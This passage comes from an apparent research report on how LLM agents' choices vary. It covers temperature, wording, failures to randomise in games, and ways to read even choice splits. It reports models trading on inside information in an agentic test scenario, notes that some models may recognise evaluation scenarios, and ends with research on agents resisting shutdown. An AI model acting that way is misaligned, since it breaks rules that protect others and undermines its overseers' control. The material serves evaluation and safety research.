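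### What happens to agents' choices

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, provide the best evidence on whether temperature changes what an agent is willing to do, which success rates don't show. They used a published scenario where a scripted history casts the model as a trading agent, which then has to decide whether to trade on inside information. They ran each of seven models 300 times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1.

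DeepSeek V3.1 traded on inside information in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6, and the rate fell again at higher temperatures. Someone who tested it only at 0 would have concluded that it rarely does this. Repeated batches at the same temperature differed by only 3 to 10 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 48-point gap.

Qwen3 235B's violation rate rose from 1.7% to about 30% as the temperature increased, with more than half of that rise between temperatures of 0 and 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2 had a high rate at every temperature, though it fell slightly as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B showed essentially no violations at any temperature. Libert and colleagues point out that these three models may have learned to recognise this scenario, so the result may not carry over to other decisions.

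The researchers also held the temperature at 0.7 and changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of messages and the names of the company and the tools. For the three models whose rates they report at both ends, these changes had an even larger effect than temperature:

| Model | Violations at temperatures from 0 to 1 | Range across temperatures | Range across prompt variants |
|---|---|---|---|
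| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% to 53.3% | 48 points | 71 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% to about 30% | about 28 points | 49 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59% to 76% | 17 points | 71 points |

The comparison slightly favours prompt variants because the researchers tried more of them than temperatures, and a larger set is more likely to include an extreme case. But the difference for Mistral is too big for this to be the main reason. An evaluator who picks a temperature carefully but tests only one wording has controlled the smaller source of variation.

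An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked models to advise a president during a confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models wrote their recommendations freely instead of picking from a list. The researchers sampled 20 replies, used software to score how similar each pair was in meaning, and subtracted the average similarity from 1 to get an inconsistency score. Replacing words with synonyms gives a score of about 0.08, and changing the meaning gives about 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

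Researchers varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 on four OpenAI models. Inconsistency fell steadily as the temperature fell, but even at 0.2 it was higher than they would expect from replies that differed only in wording.

The researchers then wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and collected one reply to each at temperature 0. These replies differed about as much as repeated replies to a single prompt at 0.2, or less for GPT-4, and clearly less than replies at 1.0. The paper's abstract describes rewording as having a larger effect than this. The inconsistency typically matched temperatures of about 0.6 to 0.8 only when the researchers changed the crisis, the countries or the model's role, and those changes could reasonably call for different advice.

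The two experiments measure different things, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Shrivastava and colleagues scored the similarity of whole recommendations, so a change in one crucial action has little effect on the score if the rest of the text stays the same. Libert and colleagues counted only a single action. Their approach is more informative for an evaluator who cares about one action, such as whether an agent breaks a rule. Their experiment is also newer and tested agents with tools.

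### Who can still set the temperature

Users of the leading commercial models increasingly can't set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already rejected any value other than the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say the settings can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's small, fast model. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts them, since a November 2026 note describes what happens when a request to it sets a different temperature.

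OpenAI's limits on reasoning models extend to the GPT-5 family. GPT-5 mini supports only a temperature of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum. GPT-5.2 accepts other values only with reasoning turned off, according to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread there. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still describes temperature as a setting users can change. People who run open-weight models on their own hardware control every sampling setting, so these models are the easiest to use for experiments on temperature.

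A temperature setting that is silently ignored is more likely to mislead an evaluator than one that returns an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores the temperature for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An evaluator who tried five temperatures through OpenRouter would get five samples from the same choice distribution, and might conclude that temperature makes no difference. The flat results for GPT-5 in the experiments by Mehta and by Libert and colleagues could have a similar cause, given the limits on that family of models.

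Mehta ran into a related problem with Gemini 3 Pro. At a temperature of 0.7, the agent took the same actions in more than 99% of runs, because the service didn't fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p below 1. With top-p at 0.95, it averaged 3.2 different action sequences in ten runs. Without the runs at the lower top-p, Gemini would have looked like by far the most consistent agent in the study. A simple precaution is to send the same open-ended prompt 20 times at a low temperature and 20 times at a high one, and see whether the replies vary more at the high temperature.

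### Which setting to test

To predict how an agent will behave in use, an evaluator should test it with the settings it will have in use. Temperature is one of those settings, and an agent run at a different temperature is effectively a different agent when measuring choice frequencies. Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't have an adjustable temperature, so the evaluator has no value to choose. For a model that does, the developer's recommended value is a sensible default if the evaluator doesn't know what users will choose, and a smaller test at one or two other values would show whether the result depends on temperature.

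Temperature 0 is convenient for finding bugs, but a frequency measured at that setting mostly reflects one path through the reasoning. Temperature 1 without truncation suits research on the model itself, because the draws follow the model's own probabilities.

Testers can also raise the temperature to find rare actions faster. If a single-token choice has a probability of 1% at a temperature of 1, it has about 9% at 2, so testers need far fewer runs to see it. Seeing it shows that the agent can make that choice, but 9% isn't how often users will encounter it. Raising the temperature also doesn't make an agent choose with whatever probabilities someone requests.

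For agents that reason at length, a result at one temperature is weak evidence about the result at another. A tester who has the model's scores for every token can, in principle, estimate the result at a new temperature by weighting each existing run by the probability of its text at the new temperature divided by its probability at the old one. In the example with three openings, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 gives runs with the 40% opening a weight of 1.16 and runs with the 25% opening a weight of 0.72, and the weighted share of A is the correct 46%.

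Over a long text, though, the weights multiply token by token. If the weights of two 1,000-token runs differ by an average of 1% per token, one run gets about 21,000 times the weight of the other, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a few runs. It's usually better to rerun the agent at the temperature in question.

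## Can a model choose at random when it should?

In some games, a predictable player does worse. A striker who always shoots left will score less often if the goalkeeper knows it, so the striker does better by varying the shots. Similarly, a shop does better if its rivals can't predict when it will hold a sale. Game theorists use the term "mixed strategy" for a plan to choose among actions with set probabilities.

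Foster's experiment tested separately whether models pick suitable probabilities and whether their choices then match them.

### A game with no safe choice

Foster used a game that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had tested on people in 2001. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom at the same time as the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Each cell in the table gives Row's prize, then Column's. The base prize is u, and k multiplies only one of Row's prizes.

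| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If Row plays Top, Column does best with Right. Row then prefers Bottom, so Column prefers Left, and Row prefers Top again. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own, and this game's only equilibrium is mixed.

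To find it, suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column's expected prizes are

Left: p × u + (1 − p) × 2u = (2 − p)u

Right: p × 2u + (1 − p) × u = (1 + p)u

If one of these were larger, Column would always choose it, and Row could exploit that. So in equilibrium they are equal, which gives 2 − p = 1 + p, or p = 1/2.

Now suppose Column plays Left with probability q. Row's expected prizes are

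Top: q × ku + (1 − q) × u = (1 + (k − 1)q)u

Bottom: q × u + (1 − q) × 2u = (2 − q)u

These are equal when kq = 1, or q = 1/k.

Row should therefore play Top half the time, however large the prize for it. If Row played Top more often to pursue the prize, Column could play Right. A larger prize changes only what Column should do, which is to play Left 50% of the time when k is 2, 25% when k is 4 and 12.5% when k is 8.

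When Row mixes equally, Column expects 1.5u from either action. When Row always plays Top, Column can play Right and get 2u every time, which is a third more.

### How six models played it

Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each played both roles with k at 2, 4 and 8, and with hypothetical base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000.

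Foster wrote 12 prompts for each version of the game by naming the actions with three pairs of letters, assigning each pair both ways round, and listing the actions in both orders. After pooling the three base prizes, Foster had 1,440 replies from each open-weight model and 360 from each commercial one for every combination of role and multiplier. The prompts described a one-time game against "another participant" and didn't suggest randomising.

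With reasoning on and k = 8, all six models chose Top, the option with the big prize, in 95% to 99.7% of replies, while the equilibrium is 50%. In 2001, 96% of Goeree and Holt's human subjects also chose Top.

The models knew at least some of the theory. Foster read a sample of 68 replies from the games with k at 4 and 8. In all 48 replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku, the model worked out an equilibrium mix, nearly always correctly, and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top. Gemini often named Goeree or Holt, so it had apparently recognised the game from the literature, but it still chose Top in 98.9% of replies at k = 8.

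These replies have some justification. The prompt asked for one choice in a one-time game, and against an opponent who mixes correctly, both actions earn the same on average. In some replies, the model made this point and then broke the tie by choosing the action with the higher joint earnings.

But the opponent may know how the model breaks ties. A company might use the same model for thousands of negotiations, and anyone who has dealt with it before, or can run a copy, can learn how it tends to choose. To measure how much an opponent could gain from this, Foster split the replies to each prompt into two halves, used one half to find the opponent's best action, and calculated what that action would earn against the other half. Depending on the model, the opponent earned between 16% and 56% more than in equilibrium.

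### Following stated probabilities

A model might play the game badly only because it picks the wrong strategy. Foster's second task ruled this out by removing the opponent and the prizes. Foster prompted the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other the rest of the time, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%.

With reasoning on, the models nearly always chose the more likely letter. Across the eight unequal probabilities, an agent that followed the instruction perfectly would choose the less likely letter in about 166 of 960 replies. Haiku and Gemini never chose it, and Luna chose it 6 times. For the open-weight models, the expected number was about 666 of 3,840. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 never chose the less likely letter, and Nemotron chose it 46 times.

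By a keyword count, about 65% of Gemma 4's replies and 82% of Nemotron's reported the result of a pretend random draw, such as an imagined number between 0 and 1. These draws almost never gave the less likely letter.

Reasoning made Qwen3.8 worse at choosing at random. Its choice frequencies were off by an average of 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18.4 points when it reasoned first. When it reasoned, it had already chosen the more likely letter by the time it answered.

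Older models failed in the same way. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, using 100 separate requests for each value of p. For all eight models, the share of "1" answers stayed close to zero until p reached 50% and then jumped to nearly 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, answered "1" only 2% of the time when asked to do so 45% of the time.

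The models took the stated probabilities into account. At even odds, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the word "sun" to "moon". When the requested probability of "sun" was 49%, it never chose "sun", even when that word was listed first. Lowering the probability by one percentage point was enough to override the model's bias, as if it had been told to name the more likely word.

Yang and Zhang also tested five models on a practical problem from genetics. A short piece of RNA matches two genes equally well, and so far 1,000 pieces have matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B. To keep the totals representative, a model should assign such ambiguous pieces to A 40% of the time. All five models worked this out but then almost always answered B. If 1,000 ambiguous pieces all went to B, gene A's share of the total would fall from 40% to 29%.

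### Why a higher temperature doesn't fix it

Raising the temperature, an obvious remedy, did not move the step when Yang and Zhang set it to 2, the highest value Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show why telling a model to choose at random doesn't help. They asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it chose A in all 200 requests. The instruction had widened A's lead over B in the model's scores from 6.5 to 14.75, making the model more likely to choose A than it was without the instruction.

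A 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Temperature divides the gap, so reaching 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17. At the service's maximum of 2, B would come up only about 6 times in 10,000.

The right temperature would also differ from request to request. For immediate answers in Foster's game, higher temperatures pushed choices towards 50/50 even when the equilibrium was 12.5%.

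### Describing without sampling

Models can often describe a distribution that they fail to sample from. Jang and colleagues compared distributions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Across five target distributions, GPT-4o's single answers had an average distance of 0.52 from the target. When it listed 20 draws in one reply, the distance was 0.03.

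That comparison slightly favors the lists, because the prompt gave the probabilities and the model only had to reproduce them. A test with real opinion surveys is more convincing. GPT-4o estimated how Americans had answered 100 survey questions, and its estimates had an average distance of 0.22 from the actual results. When it answered each question as 100 different people, described by age, party and other traits, the distance was 0.46. In a smaller test with 50 repeats, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time.

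The lists of 20 weren't really random either. Ten lists for the same target came out in almost the same order, and the coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. The model had produced the right proportions without making 20 independent draws.

Foster found the same thing when each model made ten decisions in a row and could see its earlier choices. At even odds, five of the six models got close to 50% by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. When the requested probability was one third, Gemma 4 chose that letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Random choice would produce about 12 such sequences in each case. The commercial models and Nemotron mostly kept choosing the likelier letter whenever the odds were uneven.

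Yang and Zhang saw similar quotas when they asked for ten decisions in a single reply. When asked to choose "1" 15% of the time, most models usually gave exactly one "1" in ten. An opponent could easily exploit this. Someone who has seen five heads and four tails from Gemma 4 knows that the next choice will be tails, even though the model's overall frequencies match the target exactly.

### Where the problem comes from

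The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to be a large part of the cause. Jang and colleagues compared three small models with their base versions, which had been trained only to predict text. The base versions had average distances of 0.19 to 0.20 from the requested distributions, compared with 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for the assistant versions. The developers of another model, OLMo-2, have released every stage of its training, and the distance grew at each one, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 for the finished assistant.

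A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code sampled about as well as its base model, so further training didn't always have this effect. The researchers suggest that if training rewards each answer separately, a model does best by repeating the answer with the highest expected reward. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't test it directly. The comparison covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and even the base models weren't reliable samplers.

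The problem is also worse in some assistants than in others. In the same study, GPT-5.4 chose the likelier option in 77% of replies when the target was 70%, much closer than GPT-4o's 100%. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 answered 73 most often, in 11% of replies, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time.

### Supplying a random number

If a model can't produce randomness, software can supply it. Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether and how to use it.

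In the task with stated probabilities, a random-number tool cut the average error from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. The models used the tool almost every time, usually choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. Even a perfect randomiser would show an error of 2.5 points with the commercial models' sample size and 1.3 with the larger sample, so there was little left to improve.

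*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) also found that models can reliably turn a supplied random number into a draw from a requested distribution. When the models had to make up the random number themselves, they favoured certain numbers and the draws were biased again.

In the game, the tool helped less, because nothing in the prompt told the models which probabilities to use or that they should randomise at all:

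| Model | Used the tool (k = 4 and 8) | Top at k = 8, without tool | Top at k = 8, with tool | Opponent's extra earnings, without tool | Opponent's extra earnings, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 95.0% | 55.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 96.9% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 99.4% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
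| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

The opponent's extra earnings are measured relative to equilibrium and averaged over both roles and all prizes. With the tool, they ranged from about 4% to 14% against the four models in the lower rows. Against Haiku and Luna, they were not clearly different from zero, although the smaller samples don't rule out a modest gain against Luna.

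Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions at k = 2, where the two actions are equivalent, but in only 7% once Top had a bigger prize. Gemini used it every time at k = 2 and in 38% of decisions at k = 8. These models seem to have used the tool to break ties. When there was a reason to prefer one action, they tended to take it, even though this made them predictable to an opponent.

Nemotron nearly always drew a number, but its opponent still gained more than any other model's opponent did. As Column at k = 8, Nemotron chose Left in 30.6% of replies instead of 12.5%, presumably because it randomised with the wrong probabilities.

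### Randomness from the model's own text

When no tool is available, a model can still get good results with a prompt from *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025). The prompt tells the model to write a random string of characters and then calculate its choice from the string. In many replies, the model added up the characters' numeric codes and used the remainder after division.

This works because small biases cancel out when many characters contribute. Suppose each character has an even code 60% of the time, and the model picks heads if the sum of the codes is even. If the characters are independent, the probability of heads with n characters is

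½ × (1 + 0.2ⁿ)

If 60% of the character codes are even and the characters are independent, the sum of n codes is even with probability (1 + 0.2ⁿ)/2, which is 60% for one character and 50.4% for three. If 90% of the codes are even, 0.2 becomes 0.8 and the string has to be longer to get close to 50%, but 20 characters bring the probability down to 50.6%.

Misaki and Akiba had models simulate a coin that should land heads 30% of the time. They measured errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. GPT-4o scored 0.117 with an ordinary prompt, the same as always answering tails, and 0.010 with the string method. The string method lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.070 to 0.0015, about as good as a standard random number generator's 0.0019.

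DeepSeek-R1 also played rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The programs could see all previous moves, but the model couldn't. The model roughly broke even in 100-game matches when it used the string method, and did worse when the prompt merely told it to choose randomly.

Jang and colleagues had tried a similar-sounding method, which failed. They told GPT-4o to think of a number between 0 and 1 and to choose A if the number was below 0.7. In 200 attempts, every number was between 0.23 and 0.65, so the model followed the procedure correctly and chose A every time. A made-up number depends on one or two tokens, and some tokens are much more likely than others. A long string makes the choice depend on many tokens, as long as the calculation uses all of them.

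The string method has limits. Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong, and that a model may take a shortcut, such as using only the first character. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on its own set of open-weight models and found that it helped only when a model reliably followed the steps.

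They instead trained the ability directly, by fine-tuning 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for random numbers from 24 families of mathematical distributions. One version of the training adjusted the probability of each token to match the target. For instance, if 30% of the numbers should start with "1", the model learned to give "1" a 30% probability as the first token. The other version trained the models on numbers drawn from the target distribution.

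Both versions reduced the typical error by a factor of two to four on 12 families of distributions that the models hadn't seen in training. Most models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city. For Qwen3-14B, the share of distinct answers in 100 attempts rose from 11% to as much as 49%. The main drawback was that scores on a set of school math problems fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues recommend an ordinary random number generator when the distribution is written down, because it is exact and takes less computation. Training is more useful when nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

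### Telling randomisation from noise

An agent's choice frequency can be close to a target by accident. In Foster's game without the tool, Haiku played Left as Column in 16.7% of replies at k = 8, not far from the equilibrium of 12.5%. But at k = 4, where the equilibrium is twice that (25%), it played Left only slightly more often, in 19.4% of replies.

The variation seems to have come from Haiku's reasoning. In the sampled replies, Haiku chose Right because Right had the larger equilibrium probability, or Left because Left offered higher joint earnings. It relied on different arguments in different runs, and nothing tied the frequency of either to 1/k. With the random number tool, Haiku played Left in 28.3% of replies at k = 4 and 10.6% at k = 8, so the frequency of Left followed the 1/k target.

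Producing varied output is therefore a different ability from randomising deliberately, which requires a source of randomness and a rule that turns it into the intended probabilities. The string method shows that ordinary sampling noise can be the source, but only if the agent processes it systematically.

A company that wants an agent to audit one invoice in ten at random should state the 10% rate in the instructions, supply a random number tool, and check in the logs that the agent used the tool and followed the result. Seeing the agent pick different invoices on different days isn't enough. These steps matter even more if the company has announced the audit rate to deter fraud.

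## What does it mean when an agent's choices split?

Suppose an agent finds a fault in a colleague's code and can either report it (A) or quietly fix it (B). In 40 runs, it reports the fault 20 times. At least five processes could produce this split, and some of them involve no randomness, so the split alone doesn't show that the agent is torn or doesn't care.

The agent might in effect toss a coin between A and B in every run. It might always take the option that the prompt lists first, while the tester lists each option first in half the runs. The tester might use several wordings, some of which always lead to A and others always to B. The agent's reasoning might go one of two ways in its first few sentences, after which the choice is almost certain. Or the agent might refuse to answer or give an unreadable answer, and the tester's software might count each such reply as half a vote for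 A and half for B.

A tester can often tell these apart by changing the scenario slightly:

| Source of the 50% | Swap the order of the options | Change the wording | Improve A slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss in each run | Still about 50% | Still about 50% | A rises if the options were tied, but may not if the agent has no ranking of them |
| Always taking the first-listed option | Always A becomes always B | No change if the order stays the same | A wins in both orders if position only breaks ties |
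| Some wordings always give A, others always B | Little change within a wording | Jumps between always A and always B | Some of the B wordings may switch to A |
| An early turn in the reasoning | Usually about 50% | Shifts if one opening becomes more common | Shifts if the improvement affects how the reasoning starts |
| Unreadable replies count as half a vote | Still 50% | Changes only if more replies become readable | Still 50% |

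A choice that stays open until the end, like a coin toss, can look identical in complete runs to one settled by an early turn. To separate them, a tester can stop a run after its first few sentences and restart it from there 20 times. If an early turn settles the choice, nearly all 20 continuations will end the same way. If the choice stays open until the end, the continuations will split. Someone who only wants to know how often the agent reports faults can skip this test, because the choice distribution is the same either way. The test is more useful to a developer who wants to change the behaviour and needs to know which part of the run to work on.

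A tester can easily detect half votes by keeping separate counts of A, B and neither. If each refusal counts as half a vote for each option, an agent that refuses in 90 runs out of 100 and chooses A in the other ten scores 55% for A, which looks like an almost even split. Foster avoided this by discarding invalid replies and collecting new ones. Discarding replies can also bias the result if those leading to one option are more likely to be invalid. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, 285 of Qwen3.8's 3,024 replies were cut off, nearly all in the versions of the game with unequal prizes. After Foster doubled the limit, only 7 of 8,648 replies were cut off.

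### Where two peaks can appear

The results of a yes/no choice always fall into two groups unless every run ends the same way, so having two groups doesn't make a 20–20 split bimodal. The choice frequency is a single number, 50%, so it can't have two peaks.

When a tester measures how often an agent picks an option under each of several prompt variants, the frequencies can be bimodal. Suppose there are 12 variants with 40 runs each. If the agent has a 50% chance of picking the option on every run, most of the 12 frequencies will lie between about 35% and 65%. If the wording completely determines the choice, about half of them will be near 0% and the rest near 100%. The pooled frequency is about 50% in both cases.

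The spread of the pooled results doesn't distinguish the two agents either, because the total variance is the same for both, as with the two cheating agents that had the same average. All of the variance comes from differences between runs of the same prompt for the coin tosser, and from differences between prompts for the agent that follows the wording.

A graded outcome can be bimodal within a single scenario. An agent deciding how much of a $100 budget to spend might spend about $50 in every run, or nothing in half the runs and $100 in the others. The average is about $50 in both cases, but a chart of the individual amounts would show the difference.

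In one clear case from Foster's results, the label decided the choice. Gemma 4, answering immediately as Column in a game with a base prize of $100 and a multiplier of 8, chose Left in 39.8% of replies overall. When Left was labeled Q, Gemma 4 chose it 97.5% of the time in either order. When Left was labeled F, Gemma 4 chose it 2.5% of the time if it was listed first and 10% if it was listed second. An agent that chose Left 40% of the time in every variant would have nearly the same overall share.

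For immediate answers with unequal prizes, Foster tested whether all 12 variants could share one choice probability, and rejected that hypothesis in 35 of 36 combinations of model, role and prizes.

### An even split produced by balancing

The clearest example of a misleading 50% comes from Gemma 4, which chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. It was playing as Row in Foster's game with a multiplier of 2, where the two actions are tied because swapping both players' actions leaves the game unchanged. The other models did almost the same when they reasoned. Qwen3.8 chose the first-listed action in 1,432 of 1,440 replies and Nemotron in 1,438, and the three commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360.

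The pooled share of Top was close to 50% for all six models, as game theory recommends. But an opponent who knew the order of the options in the prompt could have predicted nearly every choice. An analyst who saw only the pooled share could have wrongly concluded that the models had played the equilibrium perfectly.

The order effect was weaker when the models played as Column. At a base prize of $100, Gemma 4 chose Left in about 89% of replies when Left came first and 12% when it came second. Its choices varied between runs of the same prompt as well as with the order of the options, but the share of Left choices across both orders was again almost exactly 50%.

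When Row's prize for Top doubled, Gemma 4 with reasoning chose Top in 99.8% of replies, regardless of the order. This suggests that the order had only been breaking a tie.

### Does taking the first option express indifference?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that it does. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and, for most experiments, sent each prompt ten times.

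Models usually picked the same outcome in both orders, and larger models did so more consistently. When a model's pick changed with the order, it tended to stick to one letter. GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever outcome that letter stood for, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned strategy for expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "no preference" as an answer.

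To test whether always answering "A" expresses indifference, the researchers fitted a model that gives each outcome a value and predicts choices from the differences between values. If it does, treating those answers as a 50–50 preference should improve the predictions. They compared a version that averaged the results from both orders of the options with one that didn't. Averaging gave markedly better predictions of choices not used in the fitting, across a wide range of AI models.

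In one of their examples, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. So it clearly had preferences about money and cars, and it chose by letter only when the amount was $3,000.

But the same results would follow if the letter "A" gave an option a small advantage. Suppose a model picks option A unless option B is better by more than some amount b. It will answer "A" in both orders whenever the two outcomes differ in value by less than b, even if it values one of them more. If the car is worth $4,000 to it and b is $2,000, it will answer "A" in both orders when the alternative to the car is $3,000, take the car over $1,000, and take $10,000 over the car, as GPT-4o did.

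Averaging the orders would also improve predictions in this case, because it cancels out the advantage of "A". The test therefore supports averaging, but it can't show whether the model values two outcomes equally or just similarly. It also doesn't show that the model uses the letter to express anything.

In some of Foster's results, position affected the choice even though the options differed. When Gemma 4 answered immediately as Row with a multiplier of 4 and a base prize of $100, it always chose Top if the prompt listed Top first and never if it listed Top second. Against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action, Top earns $250 on average and Bottom earns $150. Gemma 4 chose Top in 92.3% of replies only when the multiplier was raised to 8, which increases Top's average to $450.

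Top's advantage at a multiplier of 4 was probably too small to outweigh the order. Indifference is a less natural explanation. Both actions earn the same if the opponent plays the equilibrium, but this is also true at a multiplier of 8, where Gemma 4 strongly preferred Top.

In another case, this time without prizes, Foster told Nemotron to choose a named letter with a probability of 1%. When it answered immediately, it chose that letter 37.5% of the time if the prompt listed it first and 73.8% if it came second. The instruction strongly favours the other letter, so this 36-point effect of order can't reflect indifference between two equally good answers.

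The indifference explanation works better for models that reason before answering. At a multiplier of 2, 41% of Gemma 4's replies as Row contained reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, compared with 1.2% at a multiplier of 8. Nemotron, playing Column, kept choosing the first-listed action when Row's prize increased, and about nine out of ten of those replies contained reasoning that the choice was arbitrary. Column's own prizes hadn't changed, so Nemotron may have treated the options as tied because it ignored how the bigger prize would affect Row.

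An order effect is therefore a sign that the model finds the two options close in value, and how close depends on how strongly position affects that model. To measure the gap, a tester can improve one option in small steps and note when the model starts choosing it in both orders. In the car example, the tester would try $3,100, $3,300 and so on instead of going straight from $3,000 to $10,000.

### Ties and unranked options

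Even when order has no effect, an agent may split its choices evenly without valuing the options equally. Suppose a booking agent splits evenly between a hotel by the beach and one next to the conference centre. It might value the two equally, or it might have no settled view on how to weigh being by the beach against a short walk to the conference.

Decision theorists distinguish these cases using weak preference, which means regarding one option as at least as good as another. As Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, an agent is indifferent between two options if it weakly prefers each to the other. If it weakly prefers neither, it has what they call a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

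The small-improvement test can help tell whether an agent values two options equally or has no ranking of them. Suppose the beach hotel adds a free breakfast. If the agent valued the two hotels equally and values the breakfast at all, the beach hotel is now better and the agent should choose it. If the agent has no ranking of the hotels, the breakfast may not settle the choice, because the agent still hasn't decided how to weigh location against distance.

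A proper test needs three comparisons:

- the beach hotel against the conference hotel
- the beach hotel with breakfast against the beach hotel without it
- the beach hotel with breakfast against the conference hotel

An agent with a preferential gap should always take the breakfast in the second comparison but still split in the other two. Without the second comparison, a tester can't tell whether the agent values the breakfast but still splits, or places no value on the breakfast at all.

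Noise makes the test harder to interpret. Suppose the agent values the hotels equally on average, but its comparison of them varies from run to run, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $100. A $10 breakfast then raises the beach hotel's share only from 50% to 54%, and detecting that change reliably would take thousands of runs. A tester who did 40 runs would probably see no change and might wrongly conclude that the agent had no ranking.

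Testing several bonus sizes helps distinguish noise from a gap. With the same amount of noise, a $50 bonus would raise the share to 69% and a $200 bonus would raise it to 98%. A gap would look different if the share stayed flat over a wide range of bonuses and then jumped. But the agent could also behave as if it used different rankings in different runs, which might produce frequencies much like either pattern.

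Under Thornley and colleagues' behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y only if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose randomly between them. An agent that takes X in 60% of runs therefore has no preference, though many economists would say it has a mild one. The definition suits their purpose of predicting and controlling what agents do. But a tester who uses it first has to check whether the order of the options affects the agent's choices. Gemma 4's choices in the tied game were fully predictable for each prompt, so someone who always listed Top first would have concluded that it preferred Top.

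### People who pay for a coin toss

People sometimes want chance to decide for them. Foster cites an experiment from *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), a paper by the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva. Participants chose between lotteries and could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% of them did so at least once.

This is hard to explain as indifference. If one lottery is worth v₁ to someone and the other is worth v₂, then on the standard theory a fair coin toss between them is worth

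(v₁ + v₂) / 2

A coin flip between two lotteries is never worth more than the better lottery. Anyone can pick the better one, or either one if they're tied, for free, so paying for the coin loses money. People who pay must get something from the randomness itself, such as relief from having to decide, or a way to spread the risk when they aren't sure what they want. Thornley and colleagues cite the experiment on paying for coin flips among works arguing that people often have incomplete preferences.

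Language models haven't yet shown anything comparable in these experiments. Gemma 4 mostly used Foster's random number tool to break ties. Since the tool was free, this is consistent with ordinary indifference. To compare models with people, an experimenter could deduct a dollar from the prize for each random number and see whether any model still uses the tool.

### Training an agent to choose evenly

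Thornley and colleagues want to make AI agents' choices split evenly to keep the agents from resisting shutdown. An agent with almost any goal can usually achieve more of it by running longer, so a capable agent with a bad goal might try to stop people from switching it off. The researchers propose training agents to have no preference about how long they run.

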